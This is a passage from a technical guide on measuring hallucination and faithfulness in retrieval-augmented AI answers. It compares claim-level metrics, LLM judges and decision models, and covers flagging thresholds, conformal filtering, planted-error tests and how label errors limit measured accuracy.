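A wrong passage lowered factual correctness by 0.53 and faithfulness by only 0.20. This is consistent with the model often reporting the wrong passage accurately. Such answers consist largely of supported additions, and their errors come from the search. The standard deviations are large, so individual scores overlap and no cut-off would separate the two groups cleanly.

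Training the answering model on telecom questions raised its factual correctness with wrong passages from 0.24 to 0.36, but lowered its faithfulness from 0.71 to 0.58. Roychowdhury and colleagues conclude that the trained model was answering from its own knowledge. They consider this undesirable because the system should have declined to answer, but a factual correctness score alone would have shown only an improvement.

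Telecom experts also judged whether each answer was correct, and the researchers calculated how often the experts agreed with a high score (above 0.7) or a low score (below 0.3). The "instruction-tuned" model was trained on telecom questions, and the "pre-trained and tuned" model was also trained on telecom documents.

| Mistral 7B version | Condition | Factual correctness | Faithfulness | Both scores |
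|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct when above 0.7 | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Instruction-tuned | Correct when above 0.7 | 96% | 76% | 97% |
| Pre-trained and tuned | Correct when above 0.7 | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Original | Wrong when below 0.3 | 72% | 71% | 84% |
| Instruction-tuned | Wrong when below 0.3 | 79% | 70% | 86% |
| Pre-trained and tuned | Wrong when below 0.3 | 75% | 75% | 89% |

High factual correctness was good evidence that an answer was right, and adding the faithfulness score barely strengthened it. Low factual correctness was weaker evidence of an error, since experts accepted 21% to 28% of the answers that scored low. When both scores were low, experts accepted only 11% to 16%, so faithfulness is worth adding when the goal is to flag wrong answers.

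The percentages don't show how many answers fell between 0.3 and 0.7, or how many wrong answers neither score flagged. The experts judged correctness rather than hallucination, so an answer that accurately repeated the wrong passage could count as wrong.

Roychowdhury and colleagues saved the output of each prompt, and these outputs show that some flags would have been wrong. One question asked what a feature called CAMEL Phase 3 is a prerequisite for. The answer matched the reference, and a separate prompt found the same statement in the passage, but faithfulness was 0 because the verifier rejected the statement. For another question, the search returned a passage about a different network operation, and the model replied that it had found no answer. Both scores were 0, so a rule that flags an answer when both are low would have flagged an honest refusal.

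### Deciding whether to flag the whole answer

After each claim has a verdict, a program still needs a rule for deciding whether to flag the whole answer. Averaging the verdicts hides isolated errors. If the context supports 19 of 20 claims, faithfulness is 0.95, which looks excellent even if the remaining claim is an invented medicine dose.

Flagging an answer when the verifier rejects any claim would catch the dose, but one mistaken rejection would be enough to flag a faithful answer. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts all 20 claims in a fully faithful answer is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so it would wrongly flag 64% of such answers. It would wrongly flag 19% of faithful answers with four claims, so false flags are more common for long answers than for short ones.

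If the same verifier correctly rejects 90% of unsupported claims, three possible rules compare as follows for answers with 20 claims:

| Flag the answer when | Fully faithful answers flagged | Answers with one fabrication flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim is unsupported | 64% | 96% |
| Two or more claims are unsupported | 26% | 58% |
| Less than 90% of claims are supported | 8% | 23% |

Real errors are not fully independent. A verifier that has trouble with a table may misjudge every claim drawn from it, which concentrates the errors in fewer answers. If all the errors fell in the same answers, the strictest rule would flag only 5% of faithful answers, so the actual figure lies between 5% and 64%.

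A program can also flag only answers that contain a contradicted claim. This produces fewer false alarms if the verifier rarely mistakes support for contradiction. If it made that mistake on 1% of supported claims, the program would flag 18% of faithful 20-claim answers. The rule would catch the wrong tour price but not an invented café. In the dataset by Fadeeva and colleagues, fewer than 5% of claims contradicted the passages, while well over half were unfaithful. Flagging only contradictions suits an assistant that may add background information. If the assistant must stay within a document, flagging any unsupported claim is a better fit.

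Rechecking rejected claims with a different verifier makes the strictest rule more practical. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates as the first, and a claim counts as unsupported only if both reject it. If their errors are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting a supported claim falls to 0.25%, and the share of faithful answers flagged falls from 64% to 5%.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a single fabrication, and each answer has 20 claims. One verifier would flag about 673 answers, only 96 of which contain a fabrication. Two verifiers would flag about 126, including 82 with a fabrication. Adding the second verifier would therefore miss 14 more answers with a fabrication but leave a reviewer 547 fewer answers to read.

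### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed hallucination is than a false alarm. To choose it, a team needs answers that people have labelled using the same evidence as the flag. Suppose reviewers have checked 200 answers against their context and found hallucinations in 40. The table gives invented results for three thresholds. A false alarm counts as 1 unit, the time needed to review it, and a miss counts as either 2 or 10 units.

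| Flag when faithfulness is below | Hallucinations caught | Missed | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 52 | 244 |
| 0.80 | 28 | 12 | 16 | **40** | 136 |
| 1.00 | 38 | 2 | 64 | 68 | **84** |

A museum's visitor assistant might use 0.80, and a hospital might flag every answer with any unsupported claim. If a method gives a reliable probability *p* that an answer contains a hallucination, the cut-off follows directly from the costs. Flagging is worthwhile when

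*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This formula gives a threshold of 0.33 if a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and 0.09 if it is ten times as bad. The threshold can't be applied directly to factual correctness scores, because a score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 9% probability of hallucination.

The team should choose the threshold on one set of answers and test it on another, since the best of several thresholds will look slightly better than it is on the set used to choose it. The team should also choose the threshold again after changing the verifier, the splitting settings or the type of question. A threshold of 0.80 means something different for answers with four claims than for answers with 20.

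#### Keeping false alarms rare

Some systems automatically rewrite every flagged answer, so each false alarm wastes time and computing power. These systems may tolerate false alarms on only 1% of faithful answers. A detector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how it performs under that limit. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple with detectors that judge a whole answer against its context.

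One was Lynx-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to detect hallucinations. When it reasoned before answering, it caught 82.9% of hallucinated answers on six datasets but also flagged 17.3% of faithful ones. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of faithful answers cut the share of hallucinations caught to 35.4%. The table compares its recall with and without reasoning:

| Faithful answers flagged | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
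|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| 3% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| 15% | 77.9% | 71.6% |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered recall under the strictest limit. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushes a model's confidence towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. Some faithful answers therefore get nearly the highest possible hallucination score, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them misses many real hallucinations.

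These averages combine datasets with very different results. At the 1% limit, Lynx-8B with reasoning caught 57.4% of hallucinations in answers about Covid-19 but only 5.0% in answers about company finances. Reasoning does help in some cases. On the Covid-19 questions, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from both modes raised this to 79.2%, so combining them is worth trying when the extra computation is acceptable.

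These thresholds require a graded score. The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each label. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked much worse in their tests on unsafe content, where recall at the 1% limit was zero for several datasets. Ragas' verdicts are either 0 or 1, but averaging them over several runs would give a rough graded score.

### Removing doubtful claims instead of flagging answers

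Conformal filtering uses labelled answers to set a score threshold with a statistical guarantee, then deletes every claim that scores below the threshold. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and test how well the guarantee holds.

It begins with a calibration set, a collection of questions whose answers have claims already labelled as factual or not. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is factual. Suppose an answer has four claims:

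| Claim score | Factual? |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.60 | No |
| 0.40 | Yes |

The threshold for this answer is 0.60. It removes the false claim, along with the true one that scored 0.40. The program does this for all *n* answers and sorts the thresholds from lowest to highest. If the user accepts an error rate of α, it picks the one at position

⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 answers and an α of 0.1, this is the 46th threshold. A new answer filtered at that level then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

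The guarantee covers the whole filtered answer, so it is stronger than an average of 90% supported claims. But it places no limit on how much the filter deletes, and an empty answer counts as factual. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At high target levels, the filter removed many true claims and left some answers empty.

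The guarantee also requires new answers to resemble the calibration answers statistically. When the researchers calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially for mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set brought the share back up to the target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. A team would also need to know roughly how many false claims to expect, because adding too few left the share below the target.

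Some of Chen and colleagues' findings apply to any threshold. Asking a model for a numerical score worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging five scores helped. Larger models did not consistently score claims better than smaller ones. On biographies, a small entailment classifier scored claims as well as or better than the language models. The researchers report that the classifier uses over 100 times less computation, although their own estimates for it and gpt-oss-20b, one of the language models, imply a factor of about 30.

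### Reviewing a flagged answer

A flag identifies an answer that someone should examine. Suppose the original library response, with its F1 of 0.57, has been flagged. A reviewer can find the cause as follows:

1. Compare the list of claims with the response. If the splitter has changed, dropped or invented something, correct the list and score it again.
2. Check whether the response is a refusal. If the context doesn't contain the answer, declining was correct, whatever the score.
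3. For each claim that failed, search the context for a sentence that supports or contradicts it. The context supports "It was closed for repairs", so this claim is a supported addition, and the reviewer can add it to the reference if the question invites such detail. The context contradicts the price of 8 euros, so that is a hallucination.
4. If the assistant may use outside knowledge, look up any claim that neither text supports. Otherwise, count the claim as a fault.
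5. For each fact in the reference that the response lacks, check whether the retrieved passages contained it. If they did, the model left it out or got it wrong, as with the 5-euro price. If they didn't, the search needs attention.
6. Record the cause and add the answer to the labelled set. Review a random sample of unflagged answers in the same way, because flagged answers alone cannot reveal how many hallucinations the threshold misses.

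## Testing the metric against known errors and human labels

A team can check a metric by planting errors in correct answers, so that it knows in advance which answers should score lower, or by having people label ordinary answers and comparing their labels with the metric's verdicts. Planted errors take little work to produce and have a known severity, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models make. Ordinary answers contain those real mistakes, though labeling them takes more work and the labels are sometimes wrong.

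### Planting errors of known severity

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025) at EURECOM, a French research institute, tested Ragas' factual correctness metric by planting errors in answers. Their paper, *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"), uses 100 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with long answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. They produced five versions of each answer. A0 is a faithful paraphrase, and each version from A1 to A4 keeps any errors from the previous version and adds more.

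A program makes the versions in six steps:

1. A language model paraphrases the original answer.
2. A parser finds details such as dates, quantities and names, but skips the grammatical subject of each sentence.
3. The program drops any detail that shares a word with the question.
4. A language model ranks the remaining details by importance, and the program keeps the top share, such as 80%.
5. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mixture of important and minor details.
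6. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong alternatives.

One question asks from whom the United States won its independence. A1 dates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, instead of July 4. A2 changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer has Spanish rule in place of British rule.

A good metric should give each version a lower score than the one before, so the ideal correlation between error level and score is −1. The researchers used two measures. Pearson correlation shows how closely the scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of versions:

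tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a metric gives the five versions scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The version with more errors scores lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8.

| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas factual correctness | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims from a language model, verdicts from DeBERTa | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
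| Claims from a language model, verdicts from DeBERTa | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| LLM judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| LLM judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

A sixth judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, had a Pearson correlation of −0.63. The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B give the most informative comparison because they use the same language model, which did worse as a judge than as a splitter working with a small NLI classifier. If there were no ties, its tau of −0.86 as a judge would put about 7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3% for the claim-level method. GPT-4o mini did not serve as a judge, so we can't tell from this study how much of Ragas' lead comes from its model.

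Ragas' average score fell from about 1 for the paraphrases to about 0.2 for the most corrupted versions. The high score for paraphrases is further evidence against Jeon and colleagues' explanation that their scores on the nuclear documents were low because the metric penalises different wording.

#### What the planted errors leave untested

This test favours metrics that count claims, because it defines severity as the number of changed details. The judges used a scale from 1 to 5, and their instructions allowed a 4 for slips that don't affect the overall understanding. In the independence example, every version up to A3 answers the question correctly. For "Who breaks a tie in the US Senate?", A1 moves a clause from Article I of the Constitution to Article II and changes "a total of 264 times" to "approximately 264 times". All five versions still give the vice president the deciding vote.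 A judge that rates A1 highly is following its instructions, but its scores fit the error levels less well. The results are good evidence that Ragas tracks the number of wrong details, and weaker evidence that it distinguishes acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Gharsallah and colleagues also checked the planted errors. A human expert wrote competing versions for 20 questions, and two evaluators compared them with the program's versions without knowing which was which. For each pair, an evaluator could prefer either version, accept both or reject both. Excluding paraphrases, the evaluators had opposite preferences in only two of 80 pairs, and overall they rated the program's versions no worse than the expert's.

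However, the evaluators often chose different options. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The evaluators made the same choice for 41 of the 80 pairs, or 51%. Given how often each evaluator used each option, chance alone would produce 45%, so kappa is only 0.113. Some disagreement is natural when two versions are equally good, since any preference is then arbitrary. But the check gives little assurance that each level is as severe as intended. In one example, the program changes the composer of "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" from Stephen Foster to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still begins "Foster composed the song".

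The design also omits several cases that matter for context-based answers. The program mostly replaces details instead of deleting them, so the test provides little evidence about omissions. The program also adds no true details that the reference lacks, and none of the versions is a model's answer based on a supplied context. The judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than current models.

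### Natural errors are harder to find

Another limitation is that a language model wrote these errors on request. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* shows how much easier such errors can be to detect. It compares HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote wrong answers when told to, with collections of mistakes that models made while trying to answer. One of these is the study's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 labelled examples and contexts averaging 9,300 characters. The table gives the F1 for detecting hallucinated answers:

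| Detector | HaluEval (errors on request) | RAGTruth (natural errors) | TRIVIA+ (natural errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on each dataset | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

SelfCheckGPT puts the same question to a model several times and checks the answers for inconsistencies. The trained detector was almost perfect on HaluEval, presumably because it had learned to recognize errors written on request. On TRIVIA+, the plain LLM judge had the highest F1 of six detectors, but it beat the same judge with three examples in its prompt by only 0.002.

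The judge also performed best on long contexts. Its F1 fell from 0.712 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, while the trained detector's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. TRIVIA+ may over-represent answers that share few words with the reference, because its developers selected questions where one model's answer had very low word overlap. They found that this selection had little effect on the detectors' performance.

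### Metrics that disagree with one another

Two metrics can be equally accurate on average and still flag different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers on 11 datasets in which people had labelled sentences as supported or unsupported by a source document. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. Of the sentences that at least one of them flagged, both flagged fewer than half on five of 14 datasets (one of the original 11 was split into its four parts). A team that reads flagged sentences to find out what its system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which verifier it uses.

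The models also erred in different directions. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported sentences and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the systems' room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points. A smaller version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2 points, although both models had the same balanced accuracy on that dataset.

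Word overlap influenced all five verifiers. They often rejected supported sentences that reworded the source heavily and accepted unsupported ones that copied most of its words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported sentences with high overlap. "Tours cost 8 euros" is an error of this kind, since only the number differs from the context. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, a stress test of metrics for summaries, similarly found that edits which leave the meaning unchanged can raise a score, according to Godbole and Jia.

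*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods, testing six types of metric on four datasets, with answers from 37 models and five ways of generating text. The metrics agreed only weakly with one another and often failed to match human labels. A classifier trained on dialogue did well on one dialogue benchmark but worse than random guessing on HaluEval. GPT-4 as a judge was the most reliable method overall, with a combination of five metrics close behind.

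The "mirage" in the paper's subtitle is agreement between metrics that wrongly suggests they work well. On part of the data, two metrics often agreed with the more accurate ones, but only because the two labeled every response a hallucination and most responses there were hallucinated.

### Claim-level pipelines and LLM judges compared

These studies tested different things, which may explain why claim-level scoring beat LLM judges in the EURECOM study but LLM judges came first in two others. The EURECOM study measured whether a score falls steadily as wrong details accumulate, using a long reference that covers every detail. The TRIVIA+ study measured yes-or-no verdicts on natural errors, using a long context. Neither it nor the study by Kulkarni and colleagues included a pipeline that splits both the response and a reference into claims, so neither compared its judges with a metric like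 Ragas'. Their judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, were also stronger than the open models used as judges in the EURECOM study.

The findings on paraphrase are compatible too. Ragas gave high scores to close paraphrases of short texts, whereas Godbole and Jia found the bias mainly in sentences that shared few words with a longer source. Ragas could also have wrongly rejected a few paraphrases and still averaged near 1.

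Neither design has a clear advantage for deciding whether an answer passes. Whole-answer judges did slightly better in the earlier comparison on three question-answering benchmarks, while the telecom experts accepted most answers with high factual correctness. The case for claim-level scoring is stronger when a team wants to measure gradual improvement or find the wrong detail. For example, a judge's score of 4 out of 5 for the library response would not show that the price was wrong.

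### Labels that follow a different rule

A metric can also disagree with human labels because the two follow different definitions of hallucination. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, published in October. They distinguish two rules for deciding that an answer is hallucinated:

- Under the reference rule, it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support.
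- Under the truth rule, it contains at least one claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific statement that is false.

The truth rule and the reference rule give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues call the truth rule "factual correctness", which is confusing because Ragas' factual correctness metric uses the reference rule to calculate precision.

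Three small models answered 300 questions from memory, and a person labelled all 900 answers by the truth rule. A second person labelled 300 of them independently, and the kappa between the two was 0.808. The researchers then gave seven LLM judges a prompt for each rule. The table shows the range of kappa between the judge and the first person over the three answering models:

| Judge | Prompt with the reference rule | Prompt with the truth rule |
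|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |

With the reference rule, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 answers by Mistral 7B that the person considered correct, and it missed no hallucinated answers. With the truth rule, it flagged 40 of the 147 but missed 17 hallucinated answers. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed little, so it seems to have allowed true additions under either prompt. GPT-5 mini improved when the rule changed, whether the prompt was short or detailed. Making the prompt longer and more detailed without changing the rule made no detectable difference.

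An NLI classifier that compared each whole answer with the short reference did very badly, with a kappa between 0.03 and 0.05. Over 98% of its errors were false alarms. When the researchers removed the added details from a set of answers, the reference rule's false-alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

Valjakka and colleagues don't object to faithfulness as a goal for answers based on a supplied text, but their results matter for such answers when the reference is shorter than the context. The results also show that human labels are useful for validating a metric only if the annotators and the metric apply the same rule.

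### Decision models as judges

A newer option is a decision model, which chooses from a fixed set of labels and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, also from October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five of them with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, on 9,852 items covering five types of hallucination. The type closest to faithfulness was conflict with, or lack of support from, a supplied context. It used 2,675 answers from RAGTruth:

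| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated answers missed | Other answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 |
| jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 |

The three have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. Perplexity Decider missed almost a third of the hallucinated answers, while GPT-6 Sol flagged more than a quarter of the answers without hallucinations. The remaining decision models did worse, with GPT-6 Luna at 64.0%. Even when Liu and colleagues used the best decision model for each error type, it scored 4 to 8 points below GPT-6 Sol on contradictions within a response and on violations of instructions.

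GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Most decision models were less overconfident. Their probabilities were good enough for a cascade, in which a second decision model rechecks the first model's least confident verdicts. On the RAGTruth answers, the cascade raised balanced accuracy to 84.6% at a small fraction of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Liu and colleagues chose the share of answers to recheck that worked best on the test data, but choosing it on separate data lowered balanced accuracy by at most about half a point. They gave the models whole responses, so it remains unclear how well decision models would judge single claims.

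### How label errors limit measured accuracy

These figures depend on RAGTruth's original labels. In a set the same size as this one, Yu and colleagues later marked hallucinations in 676 answers that had been labeled as free of them. Under the original labels, GPT-6 Sol raised false alarms on about 499 answers, which nobody has compared with those 676. If many of the 499 contain real errors, GPT-6 Sol is more accurate than the table suggests, and Perplexity Decider misses more errors.

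If a verifier's errors and the label errors are independent, a simple formula gives the accuracy that a test will measure:

measured accuracy = *a* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e*

Here *a* is the verifier's true accuracy and *e* is the share of wrong labels. The second term covers cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A perfect verifier can score no higher than 1 − *e*.

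This limit can be severe. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were only about 77% accurate, and when two agreed, their shared label was correct 89% of the time. With labels from one such annotator, a perfect verifier would appear to be 77% accurate. Verifiers with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would appear to be about 72% and 66% accurate, so label errors would hide nearly half the difference between them.

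TRIVIA+ tested the effect of label errors by flipping 15% of its final labels at random. The measured accuracy of its LLM judge fell from 74.9% to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% that the formula predicts. Using labels from that same judge as the truth inflated measured accuracy instead. A version of the judge with three examples in its prompt scored 93.0% against those labels but only 73.8% against human labels, because the two versions made many of the same mistakes and these counted as correct. A team therefore shouldn't validate a language model against labels from the same or a closely related model.

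### A validation procedure for one's own data

A team should first write down what the labels mean, including which text serves as evidence, whether a true claim that goes beyond that evidence counts as an error, and how to treat refusals and implied facts. Annotators need the same instructions as the verifier, with a few worked examples of doubtful cases.

#### How much to label

The number of unsupported claims in the sample matters more than the total. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of them. The approximate 95% margin of error is

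1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of unsupported claims. This gives 16 percentage points either way for 25 claims, 11 for 50 and 6 for 200. If 8% of a system's claims are unsupported, finding 50 takes about 625 claims, or 125 answers with five claims each. The true margin is somewhat wider, because claims from the same answer tend to share the same difficulty.

A random sample of 125 answers is a reasonable start. If it contains too few unsupported claims, the team can label more low-scoring answers, but should report the results for those separately because they don't show how common hallucination is. The sample should also cover every system the team wants to compare, since a verifier may overestimate errors for one and underestimate them for another.

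#### Labelling twice and measuring agreement

Two people should label each claim independently, without seeing the verifier's verdict, and a third can settle disagreements. In the first round of labelling for TRIVIA+, two more people joined when the first pair disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. If double labelling is too expensive, a team can restrict it to a third of the sample, as Valjakka and colleagues did. Annotators should also read the complete answer and mark any errors missing from the list of claims, since the splitter may have dropped them.

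The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading when almost every claim is supported. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Ragas' faithfulness score in *ragR*, an R package, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Two people judged the same 383 statements, taken from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The program's verdicts matched theirs on 90% to 93% of the statements, depending on the document, but kappa was only 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30. The program and the people seldom rejected the same statements. The two people had a kappa of 0.60 to 0.75 with each other, so the shortage of unsupported statements doesn't fully explain the program's low kappa.

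For example, if people reject five of 100 claims and the verifier rejects five others, they agree on 90 claims even though the verifier has caught none of the unsupported ones. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Along with kappa, a team should therefore report how many unsupported claims the verifier caught and how many supported claims it wrongly rejected.

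The same counts can help to correct an estimated hallucination rate:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If a verifier flags 20% of claims, catches 80% of unsupported ones and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, the corrected rate of unsupported claims is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 14%. Godbole and Jia found this correction unreliable. It halved the average error on one set of answers, from 14.4 to 7.2 percentage points, but raised it from 3.9 to 15.3 on news summaries. The correction was especially poor when they estimated the catch rate from a system that made few errors. For verifiers that give a graded score, choosing the threshold at which the share of claims flagged matches the share humans labelled unsupported worked better on all four sets they tested.

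#### Planting errors in the team's own references

Planted errors can then cover cases that are rare in the labelled sample. Each changed answer should contain one known change, including the kinds that the EURECOM study left out. For the library question, a team can start from the reference and work out the correct scores by hand:

| Change to the reference answer | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness |
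|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, with the same facts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tour price changed to 8 euros | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Tour price left out | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| True detail added from the context: "It opened in 1932." | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented detail added: "There is a café." | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

If the metric gives a different result, users can tell from the lists of claims and the verdicts whether the splitter or the verifier caused it. Twenty or thirty references with these five changes would make a useful test set. The EURECOM researchers have also released their tools on PyPI. *TruthBench* plants errors at graded levels, and *TruthScore* is a version of the factual correctness metric that lets users change the NLI model. A metric must at least do well on planted errors, but the HaluEval figures show why such a result can't replace human labels.

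#### Repeating runs and checking after changes

Scoring the same saved answers about five times shows how many verdicts change and how much the average score varies between runs. Because the answers stay the same, any variation comes from the metric and not from the system that writes the answers. If the average moves by 0.02 between identical runs, an improvement of 0.01 after a new prompt isn't evidence that the prompt helped.

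The team should test the metric again whenever it changes the verifier model, even if the provider describes the new model as an improvement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same prompt so differently that switching between them could change the measured hallucination rate by 40 percentage points or more. The team should also record the exact model version with every score and keep the labelled claims, so that it can run the old and new verifiers on the same claims.

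Only the claims that one verifier gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. Suppose the new verifier corrects 21 of the old one's mistakes and makes nine new ones. If the two were equally good, each of these 30 claims would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's exact test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare prompts. Even if the new verifier is better, the team should check whether it raises more false alarms or misses more errors, choose the flagging threshold again, and rescore old answers before comparing them with new ones. After changing the splitter, the team should run the same check, with new labels for any claims that differ from the old ones.
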